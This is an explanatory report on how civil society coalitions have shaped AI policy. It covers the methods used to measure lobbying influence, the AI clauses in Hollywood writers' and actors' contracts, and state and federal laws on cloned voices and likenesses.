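# What civil society coalitions outside tech have changed in AI policy

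## Who are these coalitions, and what counts as changing AI policy?

A civil society coalition is an alliance of groups that are neither government nor business, such as unions, churches, professional associations and campaign groups. Over roughly the past decade, coalitions outside the technology industry have pressed governments, employers and technology companies for rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Rights groups lobbied the European Union while it drafted its AI Act, and parents' groups have sought limits on chatbots. An international campaign has spent more than ten years calling for a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many of these groups long predate the current wave of AI and took up the subject when it began to affect their members' work, children or beliefs.

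This report follows United Nations usage in distinguishing civil society from business and government. *Civil Society*, a glossary entry from the UN's information centre in Brussels (UNRIC), repeats a 2004 panel's definition of civil society as associations that citizens enter voluntarily to advance their interests, ideas and ideologies. The definition excludes profit-making and governing. The panel's examples include trade unions, professional associations and religious organisations.

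### What each kind of group can do

A union's strike can succeed even if the employer doesn't care about AI ethics, because the employer still wants to reopen the studio or port. The union can then write the result into a collective bargaining agreement, a binding contract with employers that sets pay and working rules for a fixed term. The agreement protects only people who work for the employers that sign it. In the United States, most of these agreements also ban strikes while they are in force, so unions can usually threaten to strike only once every few years.

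Professional associations can influence individual practitioners directly. They write codes of conduct, and in some professions and countries they license or discipline members. A bar association that tells lawyers they remain responsible for whatever a chatbot drafts makes carelessness riskier for them without new legislation. Lawmakers also tend to treat doctors and engineers as experts in their own fields, so their associations get a hearing more easily than ordinary campaign groups do.

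Religious bodies mostly lack levers of this sort, but they have moral authority and congregations that cross party lines and national borders and meet every week whether or not a bill is pending. The Catholic Church is an exception because the Holy See takes part in some treaty negotiations as a state. Advocacy coalitions, by contrast, are campaign groups on privacy, child safety or civil liberties that can come together around a single bill, draft amendments, gather signatures and go to court. They have no workforce to call out on strike and usually depend on donors. Any of the four can lobby and most can sue, but their other powers don't overlap much, so alliances between them make sense.

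How far such powers go depends on the decision process. The political scientist Ellen Immergut made this argument about doctors in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (1990). Although doctors have a reputation for controlling health policy, she noted that governments in many West European countries had radically changed doctors' working conditions and incomes. She argued that doctors could block reform where the political system gave them a veto point, a place in a decision process where one actor can stop the outcome. AI policy has many veto points. Either chamber of the US Congress can stop a bill, and the president can veto it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty body in Geneva where governments discuss autonomous weapons, decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Veto points favor coalitions that want to stop a new rule,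 since they need to win at only one, while supporters must get past all of them.

Most civil society groups probably do not try to influence AI policy. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, surveyed its members about AI for a 2026 report. *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* reports that 17 percent of respondents said their organisation seeks to influence how AI systems are developed, deployed and regulated. Nearly half do no such work, and about a third would like to. The survey drew 293 responses from the alliance's own network, according to CIVICUS's *Introduction and Methodology*, so the figures do not describe civil society at large. Groups that answer a survey about AI are probably more engaged with it than the rest. Respondents attributed their limited involvement to a lack of money and skills, hostile governments, and secrecy, with 45 percent complaining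 that organisations using AI do not disclose when and how they use it. Disha Verma, who works on technology policy in India, told CIVICUS that funders readily pay for work on guardrails but give very little to anyone who asks whether AI belongs in policing or welfare at all.

### Coalitions with other people's money or aims

Some broad alliances are hard to classify because the organisation that convened them works mainly on AI and has its own priorities. Fenner, in *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, found that the civil society groups lobbying on the EU's AI Act split into two camps: established digital rights groups, and newer AI-focused groups that wanted action on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). She attributes the split partly to how the groups are funded. The camps can also support the same text. Unions and evangelical leaders signed *The Pro-Human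 AI Declaration* (2026). The chair of the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, helped coordinate it, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

Company money is a bigger difficulty. In 2025 lobbyists for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed a California bill on children and chatbots that the advocacy group Common Sense Media co-sponsored, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In January 2026 the two former opponents dropped their rival ballot measures and announced a joint one, as KQED reported in *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. A state filing, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), lists a committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, with OpenAI named as a sponsor in its registered title. Several people who had worked with the coalition did not know that OpenAI was paying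 for it, according to San Francisco Standard reporting that Gizmodo relayed in *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. In March EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation in Washington, joined other child safety and privacy groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it would limit families' ability to sue.

OpenAI is also suspicious of the advocacy groups that oppose it. Its attorney Ann O'Leary has said the company wants to know who funds them and whether those funders own stakes in its competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the company suspected a tie to Elon Musk because the head of one group lived in a house owned by a firm called Tesla Place. The owners explained that they had named the firm after the street.

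An alliance convened or funded by an AI-focused organisation counts as a civil society effort if the unions, churches or other outside members do work of their own, and they share the credit with that organisation. If an AI company funds the alliance or helps write the demand, the result counts as the company's policy, although earlier pressure from outside groups may deserve some credit for getting the company to take part. Alliances of convenience also count, such as performers and record labels that both want limits on cloned voices, but the performers get less credit because the labels' lobbying might have been enough without them.

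### Where a change can happen

Statutes bind everyone in their territory, treaties bind every state that joins, and both are slow to make and hard to undo. Technical standards get far less attention. A law may ask for "appropriate" human oversight of a system and leave a committee, often with many company engineers on it, to specify what a developer must build or document. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that supports a particular law, is presumed to comply with that law. A coalition that gets the wording it wants into a law can therefore still see it weakened in a committee it lacks the staff to attend.

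Labour contracts are narrower and quicker, and they involve a party with a strong reason to enforce them. Company practice is the easiest to change, since a firm can add a safeguard to a chatbot for every user in the world in a week and remove it the week after.

Whatever a coalition's target, the useful measure is how far its demand got: onto the agenda, into a written proposal, into an adopted text, into application, or to a measurable change in behaviour. Scholars divide the process differently. *Influence of lobbying in EU policy process phases* lists six steps for the EU alone, from the emergence of a problem in society to the evaluation of the policy, with lobbies' influence rising and falling along the way.

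Campaigners' own accounts often blur these stages. CIVICUS credits Brazilian groups with replacing a light-touch AI bill that industry favoured with a more demanding one, but the replacement, Bill 2338/2023, was still only a proposal when CIVICUS wrote. CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* also describes civil society as successful in advocating for a ban on fully autonomous weapons at the CCW. That could mean campaigners won a ban or only that they argued well for one, which are several stages apart.

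A coalition can win a law that changes nothing. Suppose, as an invented example, that teachers and parents demand that any company selling a tutoring chatbot to schools test it for harm to pupils and publish the results. The legislature unanimously passes a law, but the final text asks for a "suitable assessment", lets each company decide what is suitable, covers only products "primarily designed" for minors, and gives enforcement to an agency with no new staff. The companies add a line to their terms of service saying that their products are for general audiences. Two years later, no company has published a test, and pupils are using the same chatbots as before.

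A policy commitment can remain a formality for years. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito (2018), in their introduction to a volume on cross-border advocacy, report that most Latin American states ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but that Argentina took fifteen years to move beyond formal ratification. Ecuador, under the same treaty, set up an agency to coordinate its policies for children. The stages of policy change also don't always come in order. A company that expects a law may change its product early and keep the change even if the bill fails.

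### Why influence is hard to prove

Attribution means judging how much of an outcome was due to the coalition rather than to other causes. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008), a review of research methods, treats influence as a causal link between what an actor wants and what happens, and explains why such links are hard to see. Groups work through several channels at once: direct lobbying, public campaigns, and influencing who holds office. Businesses also have influence because governments worry about where firms will invest. Groups can exert influence at any stage, so a researcher who finds no lobbying on a bill may have missed the lobbying that shaped it before publication.

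Opponents also complicate the question, because a group that gets nothing it asked for may still have prevented something worse. The opposition was large on the EU's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, calculated that in 2023 corporate interests accounted for 66% of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held on the Act, and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials.

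Researchers mostly use three methods. One is to use documents, dates and interviews to trace each step between a group's demand and the decision. A well-known study of this kind by Maria Green Cowles credited the European Round Table of Industrialists with helping to bring about the Single European Act, the 1980s treaty behind the EU's single market. Her evidence was the group's access to decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. Palmiotto (2025), in *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, similarly follows the AI Act version by version to see where protection of fundamental rights rose and fell.

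Tracing handles rival explanations well because the researcher gets to know the case closely. But a researcher who finds no record of influence can't tell whether there was none or it went unrecorded, and Dür thinks the method tends to underestimate groups' influence for that reason. Much of the evidence also comes from interviews, in which lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their influence and officials have reasons to deny it. Because tracing is laborious, scholars apply it to only a few cases, usually high-profile ones. Any collection of AI campaigns risks the same bias, because campaigns that failed quietly leave little to study.

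Comparing stated demands with the adopted text is faster and can catch influence that nobody witnessed. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, whose work Dür reviews, applied a version of it to 15 European Commission proposals. They placed positions on a scale and subtracted the distance between a group's ideal and the ministry's final position from the distance between that ideal and the ministry's initial position:

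influence = |group − initial| − |group − final|

If a coalition wants a policy that scores 10 on a scale, and a ministry moves from 2 to 5, the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 5. That doesn't show whether the coalition, a newspaper scandal or a friendly minister caused the change. Some groups also get the policy they want without changing the government's position. *Structural lobbying power* (2026), a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that larger organisations reported more success even when they lobbied little.

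A simpler variant, which only compares how close each side's position was to the result, has the opposite fault and underrates groups that make ambitious demands. In the example above, an industry group that wanted a 4 would score higher than the coalition, although the ministry might have stayed at 2 if nobody had asked for a 10. Dür suspects that this is why one such analysis of the 1992 climate convention gave the United States much less influence than the EU or Japan. Campaigns for outright bans can be underrated in the same way. The choice of which demands to count also matters, because a group that wins one item in five may have won the only one it cared about.

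The remaining method is to ask people which groups had influence. It is cheap, and a well-informed respondent takes every channel into account, including the private ones. But it measures reputation. In work on European trade policy by Dür and Dirk De Bièvre, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained that they were weak and the other side was powerful. Groups may exaggerate their role to impress members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Asking outside experts doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may repeat what everyone believes about big companies.

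Dür advises combining methods, since tracing tends to find too little influence and comparing texts tends to find too much. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) did something close to this in *Lobbying Influence*. For 312 organisations active in Swiss energy policy, they compared each group's success in official consultations with its own estimate of its influence and its reputation among others. Dür concedes that nobody has a good rule for what to do when the methods give different results.

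A phrase that appears only in one coalition's letter and then in the next draft of a law is better evidence of the coalition's influence than press releases are, and so is an opponent's admission of that influence. Labour contracts are the easiest to attribute, because the union is a party to the text and the strike has a start and an end date. With statutes, dozens of groups may have asked for the same clause, some with far more money, and often the most anyone can establish is that a coalition was one of several causes.

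## What did Hollywood's unions win on AI in their contracts?

Most large American film and television productions run on union contracts. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), made up of an eastern and a western union, represents screenwriters. SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors, voice artists, stunt performers, broadcasters and others. Both bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the studios and streaming services, and their contracts usually last three years. The writers' contract expired in May 2023 and the actors' in June, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Neither contract had rules on generative AI.

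### From the 2023 strikes to the four-year deals

The writers went on strike on May 2, 2023. They had demanded that studios not use AI to write or rewrite scripts, treat its output as source material, or train it on writers' work. The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to a list of proposals and replies the guild published when talks broke down. The strike lasted 148 days. In October, members voted 8,435 to 90 to approve the contract that settled it.

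The actors struck for 118 days, starting on July 14 after five weeks of talks. SAG-AFTRA announced on December 5 that 78.33 percent of voters had approved the new contract, on a turnout of 38.15 percent.

The next strike, by video game performers, was mostly about AI. SAG-AFTRA had been trying since October 2022 to renew its separate contract with game companies for voice and movement performers. Members authorised a strike in September 2023 with a 98.32 percent vote and walked out on July 26, 2024. By then the two sides had settled many other subjects, but the union complained in *A.I. Protections Remain the Sticking Point* that employers would not promise in enforceable language to protect every performer under the contract. It kept supplying performers to producers who signed interim or low-budget agreements with its own AI terms, and by April 2025 it counted more than 195 games under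 them. The union suspended the strike in June 2025, when the two sides had a tentative deal with AI "guardrails" (Michigan Public, 2025). The strike had lasted 320 days (Fuster, 2025, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*).

While that strike was still on, SAG-AFTRA renewed its commercials contract without striking. It negotiated with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies. SAG-AFTRA (2025) reported that 96.90 percent of votes were in favour.

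The studio contracts came up for renewal in 2026, and this time there was no strike. The writers voted first, ratifying theirs by 4,282 to 456 (Writers Guild of America East, *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP*, 2026). The actors reached a deal on May 2 and ratified it on June 4, with 91.42 percent in favour on a turnout of 19.25 percent (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). Both contracts run for four years instead of three. In October, SAG-AFTRA members also ratified four-year contracts for television animation (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, 2026). Lang (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*, described these as expanding the AI terms.

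| Contract | Strike | Ratified | In favour | Votes or turnout | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers 2023 | 148 days | Oct 9, 2023 | 99% | 8,525 votes | May 1, 2026 |
| Actors 2023 | 118 days | Dec 5, 2023 | 78.33% | 38.15% | June 30, 2026 |
| Commercials 2025 | none | May 21, 2025 | 96.90% | – | March 31, 2028 |
| Video games 2025 | 320 days | July 9, 2025 | 95.04% | – | Oct 31, 2028 |
| Writers 2026 | none | April 24, 2026 | 90.38% | 4,738 votes | May 1, 2030 |
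| Actors 2026 | none | June 4, 2026 | 91.42% | 19.25% | June 30, 2030 |

The 2026 approval rates don't show that members liked these deals better, because turnout fell. About 30 percent of eligible actors voted for the 2023 contract and about 18 percent for the 2026 one. The number of writers who voted fell to a little over half the 2023 figure.

### The writers' clauses

The writers won two of their three AI demands in 2023. Under that contract, AI can't write or rewrite "literary material", which includes scripts, treatments and similar work, and AI output can't count as source material. If a studio gives a writer a chatbot's draft to fix, it must tell her that the draft came from AI, and it can't pay her only for a rewrite or cut her credit because a draft already existed. A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't make her use it.

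On its third demand, the guild won only a sentence reserving its right to argue that using writers' scripts to train AI breaks the contract or the law.

The 2026 contract keeps all of this and, according to the Writers Guild of America's summary, also requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including "any remuneration for writers", but it has no right to payment or to refuse the licence. A studio that trained an in-house model on its own library might not have to give notice, since the duty arises when a company licenses the work.

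### Copies of real actors

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real person's voice or appearance. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the memorandum of agreement with the contract's exact wording, distinguishes two kinds. An employment-based replica copies a performer the studio has hired for the film and shows them in footage or sound they did not perform. An independently created replica gives the clear impression of an identifiable real performer playing a character in a film the studio has not hired them for.

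To make the first kind of copy, a studio must give the performer 48 hours' notice, or notice at hiring if it hires them less than 48 hours ahead. The performer must sign or initial the consent separately from the rest of the contract, and time spent being scanned is paid work. The studio also needs consent, with a "reasonably specific description", before it puts the copy into new scenes. If the actor would otherwise have played those scenes, the studio estimates in good faith how many days the work would have taken and pays the actor's daily rate. It also owes residuals, the payments performers receive when a film is shown again. It owes nothing extra if the actor's existing deal would have covered the work. For example, an actor in a major television role who works three days gets no more money when the copy does the equivalent of another three.

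The 2023 exceptions were wide. A studio needed no consent for changes that left the footage "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", for routine editing, or for adjusting an actor's lips and voice to another language. The definition also covered only copies made with the performer's physical participation, so a studio could argue that it excluded copies built from ordinary footage.

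The 2026 agreement closes several of these gaps, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). A copy made without a scan now gets the same protection as one made with a scan. "Scripted" means the script the actor had received by the time they last performed the scene, so a studio can't rewrite the script afterwards and claim the altered footage follows it. Films that start shooting from July 2027 will need consent to dub with a replica. The 2023 text left the fee for independently created replicas to bargaining, but the day performer's rate is now the minimum.

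The new limits on scanning itself are modest. A studio must have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, but it doesn't have to volunteer the reason. It may not use fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except in security devices such as door locks. It must also restrict access to the copies.

Another 2026 rule protects the union's bargaining power by barring studios from using a replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the performer could have refused to work. Without this rule, a studio with many scans could in principle have kept making scenes through the next strike.

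SAG-AFTRA's other contracts handle replicas a little differently. In video games, employers pay for a voice replica by the line, at roughly ten words a line, and must report within 90 days of a game's release which characters used replicas and how they calculated the pay. According to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's reading of the full contract, employers generally can't get consent for future games when they first hire a performer.

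The commercials contract is the most explicit about what counts as a specific description. In one example from its text (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), a performer agrees that her replica may float to show how light a brand of yogurt is. The advertiser may later show the replica riding a magic carpet, because that also conveys lightness, but needs new consent to show it meditating on a mountain. When a replica does work the performer would have done in person, she gets one and a half session fees (a session fee is the basic payment for a day's performance) plus the usual fees each time the commercial runs, though the advertiser may count one session fee towards those usual fees. Unless she agrees to let the advertiser keep the replica, the advertiser must delete it and certify the deletion in writing.

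### Performers who copy nobody

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that is not a copy of any particular real person. The 2023 actors' contract sets four conditions: the character gives the clear impression of a human performer whom nobody could identify, no human voices it, it is not a digital replica, and the studio has not hired a human for the role. A studio that wanted to use one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The union could take a breach to arbitration, a private hearing before a neutral decision-maker, but could win only money.

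Advertisers accepted much stricter terms in 2025. They may not use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". If a commercial uses one alongside human principal performers, the advertiser must pay one and a half session fees, plus the running fees a human would have earned, into the union's health and pension plans, so it saves nothing on fees. But if all the performers are synthetic, the two sides negotiate what contribution, "if any", the advertiser owes.

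Hollywood expected the union to ask film and television studios for a similar payment in 2026. People called it the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress whose appearance in 2025 alarmed actors. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that the AMPTP would not consider it, because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

The studios agreed to a principle strongly favouring human performance and stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A producer must show that value over both a human performer and a digital replica of one. The agreement sets a strict schedule for notice and bargaining, and the union can go to arbitration if a studio breaks any of these commitments. Damages may exceed what a human would have earned for the part.

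### One background role, two ways

Suppose a studio is shooting a hospital drama in autumn 2026 and wants a night nurse to cross the corridor behind the leads in several scenes. It books a background actor for one day and wants to scan her so it can add her to other scenes later.

A studio that wants to scan a performer to make a digital copy of her must have a business reason and tell her 48 hours ahead, or when it books her if that is later. It must also get her consent, signed or initialled separately. If she is already working that day, the scan counts as work time. If the studio calls her in on another day, it must pay her for a full day. To use the copy in scenes she did not record, the studio must describe what the copy will do and get her consent to that as well.

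The studio owes her no further fee for using her copy in the background of the same film. However, the contract requires studios to hire a set number of background actors for a scene, and they can't use copies to meet that number or to avoid hiring the person copied. So the studio can add her copy to a corridor already full of hired extras, but it can't scan her on Monday to avoid booking her on Tuesday. If the copy plays a principal role, such as a speaking part, the studio owes her the principal performer's minimum rate for the days she would have worked, and residuals where they apply.

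A performer can refuse to be scanned, but the consent clause doesn't require the studio to hire her if she does, so a performer who depends on daily bookings may find it hard to refuse. If the studio copies her without consent, the union can pursue a claim for her in arbitration.

Suppose a studio has a digital copy of an actor who played a nurse in one film, and it wants a nurse for the sequel. Under the 2023 actors' contract, it can reuse the copy only if it pays her at least a background actor's daily rate and gets new consent, which it couldn't have collected when it first hired her. The studio could instead generate a nurse who doesn't resemble any particular person. That nurse would count as a synthetic performer as long as no actor has been hired for the role and no human supplies the voice. But if the studio put the first actor's name in the image generator's prompt and the result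 had recognisably her eyes, it would need her consent and a deal with her.

To use a generated nurse in place of an extra, the studio must notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain on the agreed schedule. It has to show that she adds significant value over both a hired extra and a scan of one. If she only walks down a corridor, it is hard to see what that value would be, apart from lower cost. The commercials contract expressly rules out lower cost as a reason, but the film contract does not define "significant value", so a studio could try that argument.

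If the studio refuses to bargain or goes ahead over the union's objection, the union can take it to arbitration and ask for more than an extra's wages. The studio might reply that the rules on synthetics protect "performers" and that the contract covers background actors in a separate schedule, although the 2026 summary refers more broadly to any "human role". Even if the union won, it would probably get only money, and a studio willing to pay could keep its synthetic nurse.

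### Are synthetics really confined to rare cases?

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, thinks producers will rarely be able to justify using a synthetic performer. He told TheWrap that they usually cite things no human could do, or characters who are themselves artificial. When a producer cites danger, the union will ask why a replica of a member wouldn't work, and he sees very little difference between what replicas and synthetics can do. He also expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit into the shooting schedule, and he thinks uncertainty about how an arbitrator would rule is another deterrent.

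Some members warned that the contract would do little to constrain the studios and argued that four years was too long a commitment when AI was changing so fast, according to the news report *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The union can't call a strike over synthetics until 2030. TheWrap's sources confirmed that the two sides never agreed on a definition of "significant additional value".

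Both sides are partly right. The comparison with replicas does constrain studios, because a synthetic performer has to beat an alternative that pays an actor. The month's delay constrains them less, since a studio can easily absorb it by planning its synthetic extras before shooting starts. The clause's vagueness could help either side, depending on the first few rulings. An arbitrator who counted savings as "value" would make the clause meaningless, while one who awarded heavy damages for a single extra would deter most studios. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the arrangement lets the parties work out the rules on real projects and make them more specific in the next contract.

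As of early December 2026, news outlets seem to have reported neither a ruling on the phrase nor a studio's use of a synthetic under the new contract. Labour arbitration is private, so a settlement could go unnoticed. The most prominent synthetic project was Tilly Norwood's. In July The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* reported plans for the film, and the union responded that audiences weren't interested in such work. A producer that hasn't signed the contract doesn't have to notify the union. The contract also doesn't bind members of the public who copy actors with tools such as OpenAI's Sora 2, which is partly why the union has lobbied for the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital copies.

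### Strikes or the studios' own interests?

There is unusually strong evidence that the 2023 writers' strike led to the AI clause. The studios had rejected the guild's AI proposal in writing and offered a yearly meeting instead. Five months later, they signed rules that matched two of the guild's three demands. The strike was also about pay, staffing and streaming residuals, so nobody can say how many of its 148 days were due to AI.

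The studios also had their own reasons to accept the terms. In August 2023, while both unions were on strike, a federal judge ruled that a work made by AI alone can't be copyrighted, and a studio doesn't want a script that anyone may copy. In June 2023, the directors' guild got a clause stating that AI could not replace its members' duties. It did so without striking, although the writers were picketing while it negotiated.

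The strike's effect on the widely publicized issue of scanning background actors is less clear. When talks collapsed in July 2023, Crabtree-Ireland accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors for one day's pay and use the copies forever. The AMPTP denied this, saying its offer limited the copy to the film for which the actor was hired and required consent and a minimum payment for any other use. The final contract contains much the same rule, but adds that studios can't get consent for other films at hiring and can't use copies to avoid hiring background actors. If the AMPTP described its offer accurately, the strike strengthened a rule the studios had already offered.

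Video game companies had also offered AI terms before the strike, but SAG-AFTRA dismissed them as full of loopholes. The union argued that its own terms were workable because many producers had signed its interim agreements. Many of those games were independent titles, so this is only partial evidence about the large publishers. Still, the large publishers signed a contract with consent, pay and reporting rules after a 320-day strike, and their spokesperson praised its AI protections in GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* (2025).

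In 2026 the AMPTP's top priority was a longer period of "labor peace", to avoid a repeat of the 2023 strikes. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), an article in the union's magazine, confirms that the studios proposed a fourth contract year and that the union accepted once they "made it worthwhile". In return, the writers mainly got health funding. Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios in bid to avoid strikes* put it at $321 million, but according to the writers' guild only $280 million of that is new company money and the rest comes from a parental leave fund.

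The 2023 strikes probably helped the unions win the 2026 clauses, because they made it more valuable to avoid another strike. But the unions may have got less than another strike would have won them. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that actors' minimum pay rises by 3 percent a year, compared with 7 percent in the first year of the 2023 contract. The payment for synthetics was left out of the deal.

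The commercials contract suggests that strikes alone don't explain which AI rules unions win. Advertisers agreed to the payment for synthetics, and not to train AI on performers' work without the union's consent, in talks that the Joint Policy Committee's *Joint Statement of the Chief Negotiators* (2025) called collaborative. Studios gave neither the writers nor the actors a veto over training, in 2023 or in 2026. The difference may have more to do with what the employer would give up than with the length of any strike. A studio's library of films and scripts is one of its main assets and a possible source of licensing income from AI companies, while most advertisers have little use for a commercial once its campaign is over.

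## Have artists changed the law on copying voices, faces and works?

Union contracts don't bind a stranger who clones a singer's voice at home or a start-up that sells the cloning tool, so performers and musicians have asked legislatures for rights they can enforce against anyone. Many American states already had a right of publicity, which lets people sue over unauthorised commercial use of their name or likeness. But it varied by state, often applied to little beyond advertising, and didn't always cover voices.

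In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", which used AI copies of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices. It drew hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming services removed it, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). The song made a gap in copyright law widely known. The law protects a particular recording and a particular composition, but not the sound of someone's voice, so an original song in a cloned voice may infringe neither.

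### Tennessee, California and New York

Three states with large entertainment industries acted first.

| Law | Lead sponsors | In force from | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Jack Johnson, William Lamberth | July 2024 | Performers, heirs, and labels on an artist's behalf |
| AB 2602 (California) | Ash Kalra | January 2025 | Performers disputing a contract |
| AB 1836 (California) | Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | January 2025 | Holders of a dead performer's rights |
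| Replica contracts (New York) | Jessica Ramos, Harry Bronson | January 2025 | Performers disputing a contract |
| Replicas of the dead (New York) | Michael Gianaris, Linda Rosenthal | December 2025 | Heirs and others who hold the rights |
| Synthetic performers in advertising (New York) | Michael Gianaris, Linda Rosenthal | June 2026 | State authorities |

Tennessee's legislature unanimously passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, and Governor Bill Lee signed it in March 2024. It added voices, including simulated ones, to a 1984 right-of-publicity law. Anyone who distributes a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person didn't authorise it, is liable. So is anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. The second rule probably wouldn't cover a general voice-cloning program,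 since its makers could point to its many lawful uses.

California's AB 2602 restricts contract clauses that let an employer use a digital replica in place of work the performer would have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it both lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses and was negotiated without a lawyer or union representing the performer. The law therefore helps performers outside SAG-AFTRA most, since the union's members already had consent rules under their 2023 contract. A performer who wins is freed from the clause, but the law gives her no new claim for damages. New York's law on these contracts works in much the same way.

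Under California's AB 1836, anyone who puts a digital replica of a deceased performer into a film or sound recording without the estate's consent owes at least $10,000, with exceptions for uses such as news, parody and documentary. In December 2025, New York tightened its own rules on replicas of deceased performers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law the same day requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is very little for a national advertiser. The union's commercials contract is a much stronger deterrent for the companies that signed it, because a synthetic performer can cost them as much as a human one.

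The best-known disputes have relied on older law. In January 2024 the estate of the comedian George Carlin sued two podcasters over an hour-long special that imitated his voice, and they agreed to take it down that April, before AB 1836 became law. In New York the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a company that sells AI voices, alleging that it had bought recordings from them under false pretences and cloned their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their copyright and trademark claims but let the actors proceed under a state privacy law that dates from 1903. The ELVIS Act had produced no prominent ruling by the end of 2025. The new statutes may still matter by making lawyers cautious when they draft contracts, but that effect is rarely visible to the public.

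### The NO FAKES Act

Under state laws, a performer in Ohio has different rights from one in Tennessee, and these laws are awkward to enforce against a platform that operates everywhere. The proposed federal solution is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act. Its sponsors released a discussion draft in 2023 and reintroduced the bill in April 2025, according to Tech Policy Press's report on a Senate subcommittee hearing the next month. They revised it again in May 2026. The lead senators are Democrats Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis.

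The No Fakes Act would give everyone an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness. It would ban distributing unauthorised digital replicas and offering products or services primarily designed to make them. A platform that knowingly hosts one and makes no good-faith effort to remove it could owe up to $750,000 per unauthorised work (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The right would last up to 70 years after the person's death (Manfredi, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, 2026). Record labels with exclusive contracts would get protection similar to what Tennessee gives them.

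Licensing rules matter to performers because the easiest lawful way to take someone's likeness is to have them sign it away. A licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically and last no more than ten years while the person is alive, according to *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult entertainment industry's trade association.

If a hobbyist clones a Nashville singer's voice and posts an original song with it on a video site, the singer or her label could sue him under the ELVIS Act, provided they can identify him and a Tennessee court has jurisdiction. California's and New York's contract laws would not help her, because she has no contract with him. Under NO FAKES, she could sue in federal court or send the site a notice, and the site would then have to remove the song or risk damages. For most people the notice would be more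 useful than the lawsuit, since few hobbyists could pay a judgment.

On June 18, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by voice vote. Supporters called the result unanimous, but Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt and Democrat Alex Padilla voiced reservations. The committee reported the bill to the full Senate on June 24 (U.S. Congress, *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026*, 2026). Before the committee vote, the law firm Manatt had already judged the bill closer to enactment than in any earlier session (*Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

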